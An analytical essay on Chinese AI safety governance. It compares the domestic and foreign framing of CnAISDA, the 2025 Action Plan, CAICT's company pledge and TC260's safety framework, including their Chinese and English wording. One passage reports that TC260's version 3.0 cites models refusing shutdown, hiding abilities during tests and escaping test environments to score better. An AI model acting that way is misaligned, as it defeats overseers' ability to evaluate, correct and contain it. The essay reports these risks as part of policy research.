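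Fu Ying gave the news on 10 February at a forum held by the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank. CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI Summit* (2025) records that someone asked her why China had not established an AI safety institute. She answered that China had set up a network with government support, equivalent to other countries' institutes, and that a network let everyone take part, share information and "actively engage in international dialogue and cooperation".

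The formal launch came the next day. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the Chinese government, chaired the meeting and said that the association would represent China in dialogue with safety institutes around the world. More than 60 experts took part, including some from the universities of Oxford and Cambridge and from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Western AI companies. Xue also mentioned a joint statement on AI that France and China made in 2024, which suggests that the founders may have found Paris more welcoming than San Francisco.

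### What the founders proposed, and what they had to work with

At the launch, the founders shared an "initiative" on international cooperation that contains six proposals. The first is a global framework in which the United Nations is the main forum and the safety institutes exchange views on common risks and good practice. The founders want it to keep countries informed about the most advanced systems and able to stop dangerous models from spreading. The second proposal is joint action against disinformation and against terrorists and organised criminals using AI.

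In the third, which goes furthest, the founders propose that scientists and governments agree on risks and "red lines", meaning limits that AI systems must not cross. In the English version they also propose to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. Such a threshold would be a level of ability or danger at which somebody has to raise the alarm. The document does not specify where the thresholds should lie, who would measure them or what must happen once a system reaches one. The remaining proposals cover information sharing, an international research network with expert panels to assess risks, and help for developing countries.

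None of the six gives CnAISDA a task inside China, such as testing Chinese models before release. That fits what is known of its resources. When Singer and colleagues described it in June 2025, it appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff. Geopolitechs called CnAISDA a loose network without a secretariat and doubted that it was an organisation. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported that little had changed by October. By then, however, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed that the government backed it.

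Some of CnAISDA's members, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models, but they did so before the association existed. The association added a name and a point of contact that foreign institutes could recognise. Its stated role, founding document and place of launch all concern readers and partners abroad. Foreign-audience signalling is the best explanation for the form and timing of the launch. The evidence here is strong and does not depend on how close the launch was to a summit, because the founders said what the body was for.

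The founders could still have been sincere. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who gave a keynote at the launch, had warned at a conference in Shanghai seven months earlier that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about AI. Chinese officials and executives attended such conferences, so his warning was not only for foreigners. The experts may also have wanted recognition abroad partly for its value at home. Singer and colleagues argue that the successful launch gave the experts political capital, which they could try to use to influence Chinese policy.

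The government's commitment is harder to judge, because backing a network without staff or a budget requires almost nothing of it. Some observers had expected the party's July 2024 call for AI safety oversight to produce a national institute that would test models. Elmgren and colleagues point out that CnAISDA is a platform for engagement rather than supervision, and that a larger role inside China would be stronger evidence that the leadership takes these risks seriously. In July 2026 CnAISDA was still holding discussions. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes a meeting that CnAISDA organised in Shanghai on how to evaluate advanced models and set standards for them.

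## What do the releases at the 2025 World AI Conference show?

WAIC opened in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 with a speech by Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, and the Action Plan came out the same day. That afternoon, CAICT released the 2025 Commitments Framework, a new version of the company pledge, at a session held by CnAISDA. The audience included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the world's best-known AI scientists. Nobody has reported any foreign guests at the release of the pledge's first version the previous December.

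WAIC's organisers want foreigners to come. More than 1,200 guests from over 30 countries and regions had accepted invitations by 10 July, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025). The foreign ministry is listed first among the ten hosts. But WAIC is also a trade fair with more than 800 exhibitors, and Shanghai officials presented it as a way to carry out instructions from Xi Jinping, who had visited in April and told the city to lead in developing and governing AI. A document released at WAIC therefore reaches Chinese companies, investors and officials as well as foreigners.

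Concordia AI staff heard Li's speech in person. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that he called for more international agreement on how to balance development and safety, and argued that humans should always control AI. He also promised support for developing countries and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. His main messages were very similar to those of his 2024 conference speech.

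### The thirteen points of the Action Plan

The Action Plan has a preamble and thirteen points, about 1,500 words in English. The first four points are about growth: spreading AI through cooperation, removing barriers to technology, using AI in industries from farming to health care, and building power supplies, networks and data centres, especially for developing countries. Points 5 to 7 cover open-source software, training data, and AI's use of energy and water. Point 8 supports common technical standards, and point 9 encourages governments to use AI in public services. Point 10 is about safety, and the last three points are about international institutions. They call for the United Nations to be the main forum, for leading AI countries to help poorer ones, and for companies and think tanks from different countries to talk to each other.

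Point 10 is the longest of the thirteen, but by a rough word count it makes up only about 12% of their English text. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) includes a few safety measures elsewhere, including safety guidelines for open-source communities, regular safety assessments of AI in public services, and platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety tests. Even counting these, more than three-quarters of the plan covers subjects other than safety. Liang Zheng, a Tsinghua professor interviewed for Global Times' *中国发布人工智能全球治理行动计划,传递出哪些信号?* (2025), listed the plan's priorities in a similar order, with development first and governance last.

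Point 10 recommends risk assessments, a testing system, sharing of information about threats, emergency responses, and more research into making AI systems safe and understandable. It does not name any catastrophic danger, such as biological weapons or loss of human control, or set thresholds or deadlines. CnAISDA's founders had gone further in Paris five months earlier by proposing warning thresholds for systems that might threaten human existence.

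It isn't clear who is supposed to carry out the plan. Concordia AI points out that no government body has publicly taken on the task, and that the plan was released under the conference's name rather than directly by the central government. Huanqiu's *共绘全球人工智能发展蓝图* (2025), a Chinese news report, names the foreign ministry as the issuer. Whoever issued it, the plan contains an appeal to other countries to cooperate but no specific instructions for Chinese companies or regulators, so it looks much more like a signal to foreign audiences than domestic rule-making.

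### Was the plan a reply to Washington?

The United States published its own AI Action Plan on 23 July, three days before the Chinese one. *China unveils Global AI Governance Action Plan two days after US strategy* (2025), from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, counted the gap as two days. The Chinese plan may look like a response to the American one because they came out so close together and have such similar names.

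However, WAIC's organisers had fixed the date at least four weeks before the American plan came out. Their notice to journalists, *2025世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议记者报名通道开启!* (2025), is dated 25 June and gives 26 to 28 July for the forums. By 10 July Shanghai officials had also announced a high-level meeting on AI governance and the session at which CAICT would later release its framework. The foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs took part in the briefing where they announced these.

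The American release date had a separate cause. Donald Trump's executive order of 23 January 2025 gave advisers 180 days to submit an AI action plan, and the deadline fell on 22 July. The three-day gap between the American and Chinese releases is not enough to prove that the Chinese one was a reply. The Chinese date was public first, so the same gap could equally be used to argue that the US government hurried to publish before the Shanghai conference.

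The date was already fixed, so China did not choose it in response. The foreign ministry could still have written the text in response, because a few officials could draft 1,500 words in three days. Getting ten host bodies to accept a new text in that time would have been harder, though some may not have had to approve it.

The plan was also one of five results the organisers presented at the conference. According to Huanqiu, the others were a new centre for AI governance, a collection of Chinese AI projects abroad, an initiative on open-source cooperation and an early-warning system for dangerous weather. The industry ministry had announced the open-source initiative by 10 July, as AI在线's *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology will release* (2025) reported. So at least part of the package existed or was being prepared two weeks before the American plan. No one has published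 similar evidence for the Action Plan itself.

The content also gives little reason to suspect a hurried reply to the American plan, since all thirteen points can be explained without it. The Chinese document builds on two United Nations agreements from September 2024, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact. Its proposals for helping developing countries continue a plan that China's foreign minister announced at the UN that same month. Its call to remove technology barriers comes closest to a response, but China had already been complaining about American export controls for years.

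China could still have prepared for the American plan without seeing it, because the January order gave a rough date for it. The foreign ministry might have expected a plan about American dominance and decided to offer one about cooperation, as a deliberate contrast though not strictly a reply. Officials could also have changed a few sentences at the last minute. We cannot rule out either possibility without earlier drafts or an account from someone involved.

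There is better evidence that the contrast between the American and Chinese plans was useful to China once both were out. CADE contrasted an American strategy of promoting American models with a Chinese one that stressed cooperation and fair development. According to Concordia AI, China's science minister described technological monopolies as a major problem at a ministerial meeting during the conference. Global Times reported favourable coverage in German and Singaporean media on the day of the release. Chinese officials and journalists could benefit from the comparison even if the plan wasn't written to invite it. The Action Plan was very probably meant for foreigners, but it probably wasn't written as a reply to Washington.

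### What CAICT added to the company pledge

The 2025 Commitments Framework allows a better test of motive, because the same organisation had published an earlier version for a different occasion. If CAICT adapted the pledge for foreigners, the changes should show it.

Concordia AI found no changes to the first five promises, which cover safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure and transparency. The sixth promise originally covered only research on frontier safety. In the new version, the companies also promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. CAICT also removed the references to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and to AI in robots and other physical machines.

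In the seventh promise, which is new, companies agree to join international discussions on AI safety and share their experience of identifying and reducing risks. They also promise to improve public understanding of AI and help close the gap between countries with and without it. Five more companies had signed by then: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecommunications company ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin.

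This seventh promise is fairly strong evidence of signalling. A Chinese regulator gains little from a company's promise to talk to foreigners, while the foreign scientists at the session were the people who might take up the offer. CAICT wrote that the additions showed Chinese industry's willingness to work closely with partners around the world. Companies that already want to attend international conferences also give up nothing by promising to do so, and foreigners would learn little from their attendance about how carefully they test their models.

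Part of this could have a domestic explanation. The seventh promise resembles points 12 and 13 of the Action Plan, which call for better AI skills, help for countries that lack AI, and more dialogue between companies. CAICT may have wanted to align the companies with official diplomacy, and the companies may have accepted the new promise mainly to please the government. In that case, the companies would have been addressing Chinese officials, even though the diplomacy they were supporting was meant for foreigners.

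The addition on misuse is more ambiguous. It covers a danger that worries many foreign AI scientists, and Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's president, warned at the same session that AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But CAICT did not mention those weapons in the pledge or explain which fields it meant by "frontier". If it had mainly wanted to impress Hinton and Bengio, it could easily have named the dangers. Chinese experts were also discussing such risks among themselves, so independent development can explain this change about as well as signalling can.

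CAICT wrote in its Chinese-language account that international colleagues at WAIC had highly praised the companies' voluntary commitments. This praise could also help CAICT within China, by persuading more companies to sign or by showing the industry ministry that the project was worth supporting.

### A different occasion for TC260

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is a useful comparison because it covers many of the same risks and has an official English version, but the committee does not release it at WAIC. Each of its three versions came out on a Monday in September, during China's Cybersecurity Publicity Week.

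The Week is a public education campaign that would attract few foreign diplomats. In 2026 its ten organisers included the Communist Party's propaganda department, the police ministry, the central bank and the national women's federation, but not the foreign ministry (萧 and 王, *2026年国家网络安全宣传周开幕式在山东济南举行*, Xinhua, 2026). The programme included a job fair and special days for schools and banks. TC260 released version 3.0 at the opening ceremony, alongside results from tests of AI in cybersecurity and a list of home cameras registered under a security labelling scheme.

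The Cyberspace Administration of China oversees TC260 and co-hosts WAIC, which is a more international event than Cybersecurity Week. Version 2.0 of the framework came out at Cybersecurity Week, only seven weeks after the 2025 WAIC. The drafters may not have been ready in July, but they could also have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. Sheehan and Singer take the choice of Cybersecurity Week over the General Assembly as one reason to think the framework is mainly for domestic use. China brought a different document to the UN that month, an initiative on international cooperation in applying AI across the economy.

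A year earlier, the foreign minister had taken the capacity-building plan to the UN two weeks after version 1.0 of the safety framework was released, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. In both years, Chinese officials presented the safety framework at home and a document mainly about development abroad.

### How the framework changed

In version 1.0, TC260 divided risks into those built into AI technology and those from its use. It mentioned biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that humans could no longer control, but offered few technical measures against them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares this version to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual.

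Version 2.0 added a third group of risks, such as lost jobs and other effects on society, and a way to grade risks by how capable a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. It warned that extremists might use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposed removing sensitive material on these weapons from training data, and building in emergency controls in case humans lose control of a system. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. This was a practical step for Chinese regulators and companies, and it did not require foreign approval.

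In version 3.0, TC260 focused on AI agents and gave them their own risk management framework in an appendix. One passage describes reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to get better scores. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people might be unable to predict or control its progress.

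The framework is therefore more specific about catastrophic risks than the Action Plan, which was the one written for foreign governments. If Chinese institutions discussed these dangers mainly to win over foreigners, we would expect the Action Plan to be more specific. This is good evidence that at least some of the concern is genuine or serves a domestic need. It doesn't show that the authorities put catastrophic risks ahead of forbidden content, which Sheehan and Singer consider the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

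The English translation suggests that TC260 still wants foreigners to read the framework. Version 2.0 calls for cooperation through the UN, the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Version 3.0 names the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang had proposed in Shanghai. Sheehan and Singer describe the framework's international purpose as leading by example rather than preparing for any particular agreement. Foreigners are a real audience, but most of the evidence suggests they are not the main one.

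### Version 3.0 and the Xi–Trump meeting

Version 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were due to meet at the White House. AI was among their subjects, according to PBS News' *Trump and Xi Jinping will hold talks in Washington on trade, AI* (2026). The day before the meeting, Concordia AI published a brief whose headline presented the new framework as a source of clues about China's position. That reading was sensible, but the framework could have helped Americans prepare for the meeting even if its drafters never thought about it.

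Judging by the dates alone, the organisers of Cybersecurity Week could in principle have arranged it with the summit in mind. On 23 July, Trump publicly named 24 September as the day of Xi's visit, as China Economic Review reported in *Trump says Xi will visit US on September 24* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed the visit only on 21 September, according to China Daily's *Xi to pay state visit to US from Sept 23 to 25* (2026), but officials in Beijing must have known about it earlier. The organisers gave the Week's dates at a press conference on 1 September, after Trump's announcement (王, *2026年国家网络安全宣传周将于9月14日至20日举办*, Xinhua, 2026).

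The earlier releases make this unlikely. TC260 had published its framework in the second or third week of September in both previous years, when no Xi–Trump meeting was near. Anyone could have predicted the date of version 3.0 to within about a week from this pattern alone. The day before the release, Jinan Daily's preview of the Week, *一场国家级盛会的"济南之约"* (2026), also listed version 3.0 among the results due to come out there. Release at that time was very likely whether or not TC260 cared about the summit, so the date is almost no evidence that it did.

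Other foreign events were just as close to the release. *CEIAS Considers* (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that leaders of the BRICS countries, including Xi, met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September. On the day of the release, China's foreign ministry publicly rebuked Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, over an essay that described AI development as a race between democracies and authoritarian states, according to *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026). Version 1.0 also came out one day after Chinese and Western AI scientists finished a meeting in Venice. Some foreign event will probably fall near any September release.

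The regular date does not prove that the summit had no influence on the content, because TC260 could have kept its usual week and still changed the text with American readers in mind. But the new version lists export controls as a risk and accuses unnamed countries of maliciously blocking the global AI supply chain. American readers would have recognised their own country in that passage, and it seems a poor way to win their goodwill before a meeting. It could have been a bargaining message, but the official notice carried by Xinhua attributes the new version to changes in AI technology and new problems in governing it, and does not mention the talks.

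The date of the Action Plan is also limited evidence, because WAIC has taken place every July since 2023. The choice of event is more informative, since Chinese officials presented the Action Plan to an international audience and the TC260 framework to a domestic one, although both were available in English. The company pledge had no regular release date, so the best evidence comes from comparing its two versions. CAICT first released the pledge in China in December and later presented it at WAIC, which many foreign guests attended. The only entirely new promise in the WAIC version was to cooperate internationally.

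## Do the Chinese and English texts say the same thing?

They mostly do. CAICT published the 2025 Commitments Framework with the English translation directly below each Chinese paragraph. Both versions contain the same seven promises and the same obligations. The differences are in the preamble and in single words, but a few suggest that whoever wrote the English had foreign readers in mind.

### The company pledge, line by line

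The table compares the two versions part by part, with a literal translation of the Chinese where the English departs from it.

| Part | What matches | Where the English differs |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | AI brings unpredictable risks; industry should regulate itself; safety supports development | "society's trust" (社会信任) became "the trust of the international community"; "promote" (促进) became "ensure" |
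| 1. Safety teams | Specialist teams, a person in charge, precautions for open-source releases, risk management from development to deployment | Baselines "that fit actual needs" (符合实际需求) became "realistic" baselines |
| 2. Testing | Simulated attacks before each release or update; reliability tests in the same five fields, in the same order | "rigorously" added |
| 3. Data | Protection against tampering with training data, encryption, access controls | "illegally output" (非法输出) became "unauthorized outputs" |
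| 4. Infrastructure | Monitoring, simulated break-ins, emergency procedures | "robust" and "clear" added |
| 5. Transparency | Disclosure of safety practices, models' limits and possible risks | "publicly disclose" (公开披露) became "provide clear information" |
| 6. Frontier research | Research, publication of findings, prevention of misuse in high-risk situations | "challenges" became "pressing challenges" |
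| 7. Cooperation | International dialogue, shared experience, public education, skills training | "help bridge the intelligence divide" (助力弥合智能鸿沟) became "with a focus on bridging the global intelligence divide" |

The most telling difference is about trust. In the Chinese preamble, the issuers describe self-discipline as key to winning 社会信任 (*shehui xinren*), the trust of society, which a Chinese reader would normally take to mean the public at home. In the English, they hope to gain the trust of the international community. The issuers then accept supervision by 社会各界, "all sectors of society", which is "all stakeholders" in the English.

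The first change, in the preamble, was probably deliberate. The English version translates the same word, 社会, as "society" in the sixth promise and as "social" in "social responsibilities" in the seventh, so the translators evidently knew its ordinary meaning. The change could still have been an accident, because the usual Chinese term for the international community is 国际社会, literally "international society", and a translator may have read 社会 as a short form of it.

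The word "global", which appears only in the English text of the seventh promise, is weaker evidence. The "intelligence divide" is the gap between people who benefit from AI and people who do not. The Chinese sentence is about science education and skills training, and a Chinese reader could think of the elderly or poor villages as easily as poor countries. Only the English makes clear that the gap is between countries. However, the promise opens with international cooperation, so a translator may have thought "global" was implied.

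Other changes don't fit an attempt to impress foreigners. In the Chinese version of the fifth promise, the companies say they will publicly disclose their models' functions and limits, but in the English they promise only to provide clear information about them. Anyone trying to win over foreign scientists would have little reason to weaken a promise on transparency. Words such as "rigorously" and "robust" make the English sound a little firmer without committing the companies to anything more.

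The translation of *anquan*, which means both safety and security, also looks more like ordinary care than an attempt to persuade. The word occurs 22 times in the seven promises. The translators used both English words 12 times, "security" alone seven times and "safety" alone twice, and left the word out once. They used "security" alone for data and infrastructure, and "safety" alone next to "reliability", which is how English-speaking specialists would use the two words.

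Independent translators also use both "safety" and "security" when they are unsure. New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of an earlier pledge drafted by the industry alliance AIIA, has "secure/safe and controllable". ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, also uses both in its title. CAICT's own translators sometimes combined the words clumsily, turning 安全治理, "safety governance", into "safety, security and governance", as if governance were a separate item.

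### The earlier English version

The China AI Industry Alliance's English text of the 2024 Commitments already referred to earning the trust of "the global community", so CAICT did not add this appeal to foreigners for the Shanghai conference. The 2024 text also contained the words "rigorously", "robust" and "pressing". The copy in the AGORA archive is unofficial, but it lists only the seventeen original signatories, so it very probably predates the July version. However, the English may not have come out on the same day as the Chinese.

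In July, CAICT's editors revised the English again and brought it closer to the Chinese in several places. They changed a "database" uploaded by users to a "knowledge base", the literal meaning of 知识库. They also replaced "share" with "disclose", the literal meaning of 披露, but forgot to change the preposition, so companies now "disclose research findings with the public". In the sentence about trust, they changed "key to earning" to "a critical foundation for gaining" and "global" to "international", but still did not match the Chinese, which has "society". This makes it less likely that they simply overlooked the mismatch.

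The editors also changed how they translated *anquan*. The English title in December had only "Safety", and the text usually put "safety" before "security". In July "security" came first. Between those dates, Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. CAICT may have wanted to keep up with foreign usage, or it may just have wanted a fuller translation. If the aim had been to please Hinton, Bengio and other scientists worried about AI safety, the old title would have been a better choice.

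The list of signatories in the earlier English text suggests that the pledge was not part of a careful publicity campaign. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Beijing Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". These are translations or transcriptions of the companies' registered Chinese names, and few foreigners would recognise them. Unless AGORA's editors translated the list themselves, the alliance published an English pledge without making it obvious that DeepSeek, China's best-known AI start-up, had signed it. The alliance wanted foreigners to be able to read the pledge, but it does not seem to have tried hard to impress them.

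### CnAISDA's two names

CnAISDA's Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, which DigiChina translates literally as the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Its official English name, the China AI Safety and Development Association, puts safety before development, replaces "network" with "association" and omits "research".

Singer and colleagues consider these choices "clearly strategic" and suggest that the founders may have wanted to emphasise safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. English grammar did not require the change of order, and it is unlikely to be a translator's habit. The anonymous website that already used the Chinese name in September 2024 kept the original order in English, as "China AI Development and Safety Network".

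The order could have a more innocent explanation than a wish to hide China's interest in development. "AI safety" is a fixed expression in English, and keeping it intact made the association easier to recognise as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes. Its web address contained "aisi", the usual abbreviation for such an institute. The Chinese order may not reflect the founders' priorities either, because "development and security" is a standard pairing in official Chinese. The foreign ministry used it in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, in a sentence calling for equal emphasis on both.

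The change from "network" to "association" may have had a practical purpose. Singer and colleagues point out that foreigners could have confused a Chinese "network" with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. If so, the founders weren't trying to mislead anyone, but they still chose the English name with foreigners in mind, since nobody reading the Chinese name would have confused the two.

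The founders did not name the body consistently in English, though. Fu Ying called it a "network" in an English-language newspaper article published the day after the launch. The Tsinghua institute that co-hosted the launch put "development" before "safety" in the headline of its own English account. If the word order was part of a plan to reassure foreigners, not everyone involved followed it.

The initiative that the founders shared in Paris gives some further support to Singer and colleagues' reading. In its Chinese introduction, countries remain willing to cooperate on "AI development and safety governance" (人工智能发展和安全治理). The English version omits development and has only "AI safety and governance". As in the association's name, the English gives development less prominence than the Chinese does.

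A more important difference concerns systems that could threaten human existence. In English, the founders propose to "set early warning thresholds" for them. In Chinese, they propose only to 进行预警, "give early warning". Foreign specialists consider thresholds very important because a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable. An English reader could therefore think the founders had proposed something more definite than the Chinese text does. A translator may have added the word assuming that a warning system needs thresholds, but the term would also appeal to foreign safety institutes.

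The Chinese version also mentions "red lines" (红线) and "existential risks" (生存性风险), so the founders did not reserve the frightening parts for foreigners. It is more specific than the English in one respect. It proposes an international group of experts to identify risks and to test and assess AI systems, whereas the English omits the testing. The English includes a call to combat "the manipulation of public opinion" that is missing from the Chinese. But the same idea appears in the foreign ministry's Chinese text of the 2023 Initiative, as 操纵舆论, so there was little reason to hide it from Chinese readers. The English phrase could be left over from an earlier draft.

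### The Action Plan and TC260's framework

The government's Action Plan shows much less sign of adaptation. The Chinese text printed by Huanqiu and the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs have the same thirteen points in the same order, and most sentences correspond closely. In point 10, on safety, every proposal appears in both languages. Point 12 contains 弥合智能鸿沟, the phrase that CAICT's translators expanded in the company pledge. The ministry's translators wrote "bridge the AI divide", without "global", although the word would have been accurate in a point about helping developing countries.

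The two texts differ in small ways. In the Chinese, AI "can also be" (也可以是) an international public good, while in the English it is one. Point 11 refers to a planned United Nations body as an "international AI scientific panel" in Chinese and the "Independent International Scientific Panel on AI" in English, most likely because the drafters used a shorter form of the name and the translators used the official English one. The translators also rendered *anquan* as "security" in point 8, on technical standards, and as "safety" in point 10.

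Diplomats had good reason to want a close translation. On 30 July 2025, four days after the release, China's representative sent the plan to the UN Secretary-General. *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (United Nations, 2025), the Spanish edition of the letter, gives English as the original language. Other governments would work from that text or from translations of it, so a promise added to the English for effect could have embarrassed China in a negotiation.

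TC260's translators were, if anything, too literal for foreign readers. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) includes among its principles a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a word-for-word translation of a phrase in the Chinese text of the foreign ministry's Initiative (共同、综合、合作、可持续的安全观). The translators also kept the original order in "equal emphasis on development and security", which CnAISDA's founders reversed.

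TC260 left in passages that many Western readers would find strange or unwelcome. The English text warns of threats to "ideological security", of AI used for "cognitive warfare" and of changes in traditional views on "employment, fertility, and education". It also complains about export controls, which it calls "unilateral coercive measures", a complaint TC260 repeated in version 3.0. The heading for one group of risks, "information and content safety", may sound milder than it should, because specialists on China usually write "content security" for controls on politically forbidden material. But "ideological security" appears in the paragraph directly below, so the heading does not hide much. Stock phrases cannot show that every sentence matches, but they do show that TC260 was not removing Chinese political language for foreign readers.

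State media were inconsistent about the framework's English title. Xinhua used "security" for the first version, but *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025), in the state-run China Daily, used "safety" for the second. The word in the title is therefore weak evidence.

### What the adapted wording proves

The texts from CAICT and CnAISDA are therefore adapted for foreign readers in a way that official Chinese translations generally are not. The same people may have worked on both bodies' texts, but neither body has named its translators.

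The amount of adaptation in a translation, however, is not a good measure of how far a document was aimed abroad. The Action Plan is among the texts compared here that were most clearly meant for foreigners, yet its translation is very close to the Chinese. The foreign ministry was already addressing other governments when it wrote the Chinese, so the translators had little to change. CAICT's translators changed "society" to "the international community", presumably because the Chinese sentence had not been written for foreign readers.

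The best-known mismatch between the Chinese and English versions of the company pledge is fairly strong evidence that the English version was written for foreigners. It is also some evidence that the Chinese version was written for people in China, which counts against the view that the pledge was only for show abroad. A pledge meant only to impress foreigners would not have needed a separate appeal to Chinese society. This second inference is weaker, because Chinese industry pledges often appeal to the public and CAICT could have included the appeal out of habit.

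The companies did not promise anything in English, such as halting development, that they left out in Chinese. The closest case is the "thresholds" in CnAISDA's initiative, but the initiative was a proposal to other countries and did not bind any Chinese company. CnAISDA also shared both versions in the same document, so anyone who read both languages could see the difference.

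## Were Chinese readers told the same things as foreigners?

Chinese readers were mostly told the same things as foreigners. They could see the 2025 Commitments Framework and the Action Plan at least as early as foreigners could, and party leaders have warned officials about AI in some of the same words they later used in front of foreign guests. CnAISDA is the exception, because its founders introduced it mainly in English and did much less to publicize it in China.

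### CnAISDA at home and abroad

Five days before the Paris launch, DigiChina found that CnAISDA's website was only in English and had many dead links, and that there were "only a few references" to the association on Chinese social media. The small number of references means little, because the association had not launched yet. The English-only website is more informative, because eight Chinese institutions had put their names to a site that many people in China could not comfortably read.

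The launch reached China. According to the organisers' account, published by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, the Chinese platforms ifeng, Weibo and Sohu carried it live, as did CGTN, the international arm of Chinese state television. The organisers counted more than 140,000 online viewers, a small number for platforms of this size, and did not say where those viewers were. Just over 150 people had registered to attend in Paris, so if a tenth of the online viewers were in China, they outnumbered the people registered by about ninety to one.

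Fu Ying's newspaper article about the network appeared on 12 February in the South China Morning Post, an English-language paper in Hong Kong. Three days later her think tank, Tsinghua CISS, published her Paris remarks in Chinese, with an English version underneath, in *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025). Chinese readers got the same news about the network as foreigners. They could also read her 2019 remark to Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, that intelligent machines would be more likely to win if countries used them against each other.

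Fu Ying therefore announced the network in Chinese as well as English, but the English version came first, and a university think tank's website probably has far fewer readers than a newspaper. When Tsinghua CISS reposted the newspaper article on 21 February, its editors added a Chinese summary that covered geopolitics and China's general approach to AI but left out the network. They apparently did not think a new safety institute was the main news for Chinese readers.

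Singer and colleagues could not find a Chinese version of the founders' website in June 2025, and Elmgren and colleagues reported in October that there still wasn't one. The American organisation MIRI, which warns about the dangers of superintelligent AI, consulted the site's "About Us" page in April 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives the page's text in English, without indicating whether a Chinese version also existed. The founders may have added one since October 2025, but no published account confirms it.

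CnAISDA's website may have no Chinese version because its eight members can publicise their work on their own Chinese sites, and because a network with no staff or budget may not want to maintain two versions. An English-only site fits the founders' account of CnAISDA as a point of contact for foreign institutes, but it does not suggest that they wanted to hide the association from people in China.

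CnAISDA also addressed Chinese audiences. It hosted several panels at the 2025 World AI Conference, on subjects including how to check that countries keep AI agreements and the wider risks from AI agents. Elmgren and colleagues say the panels were well attended and think many in the audience were hearing these ideas for the first time. Many of those people were probably Chinese, since the conference had until then been almost entirely domestic.

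A year later, seventeen months after Paris, the association's main audience was still abroad. Its main event at the conference was a closed-door meeting of more than 70 people, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and other countries, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. A report on the meeting by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance still described CnAISDA as representing China in exchanges with safety institutes around the world.

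### The company pledge in the Chinese technology press

For the 2025 Commitments Framework, by contrast, CAICT issued a Chinese account of the release with the full text in both languages, and a Chinese cybersecurity site republished it. The technology news site IT Home ran its own version on 30 July, four days after the release. NetEase, a large Chinese news portal, carried IT Home's article, and so did a Chinese electronics trade site the next day.

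These sites were for engineers, security staff and people interested in technology, who might work for the signatories or buy from them. Foreign officials had little reason to read them. CAICT would have had no reason to publish a detailed account in Chinese if it had wanted the pledge to be seen only abroad.

CAICT printed the Chinese and English texts together, so any Chinese reader who knew some English could also see that they differed on trust. CAICT evidently did not mind readers at home seeing its appeal to foreigners, which makes it less likely that the translators were trying to give the two audiences different messages.

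IT Home's editor cut the sentence about praise from foreign colleagues but kept CAICT's promise to put the pledge into practice through disclosure and testing. The editor, who had no stake in the project, seems to have found the practical plans more newsworthy.

This coverage is moderate evidence that CAICT wanted an audience in China, but it doesn't show that the pledge became widely known there. NetEase and the trade site reprinted IT Home's article, so the three appearances reflect one journalist's decision to cover the story. Technology sites also publish many announcements that few people remember.

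### The Action Plan's time stamps

The foreign ministry published the Action Plan in both Chinese and English, and Chinese readers seem to have had it almost eleven hours before foreigners. The Chinese page is timestamped 13:02 on 26 July 2025, according to a German machine translation of it, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Aktionsplan zur globalen Governance der künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025). The ministry's English page is timestamped 23:55 on the same day.

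However, the time stamps are weak evidence of which version was posted first. A stamp can show when a page was first posted, when it was last changed, or a time that an editor entered by hand. The English stamp begins with "Updated", which could mean any of these. The English page's web address contains the date 29 July, three days after its stamp, while the Chinese page's address contains 26 July, the same day as its stamp. The ministry may have posted the English version on the 29th and dated it to the day of release, or moved an earlier page to a new address.

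Both clues still suggest that the Chinese page came first, by either eleven hours or three days, but they concern only the ministry's website. The organisers could have handed out printed English copies in Shanghai that morning, and another official site could have published the translation earlier.

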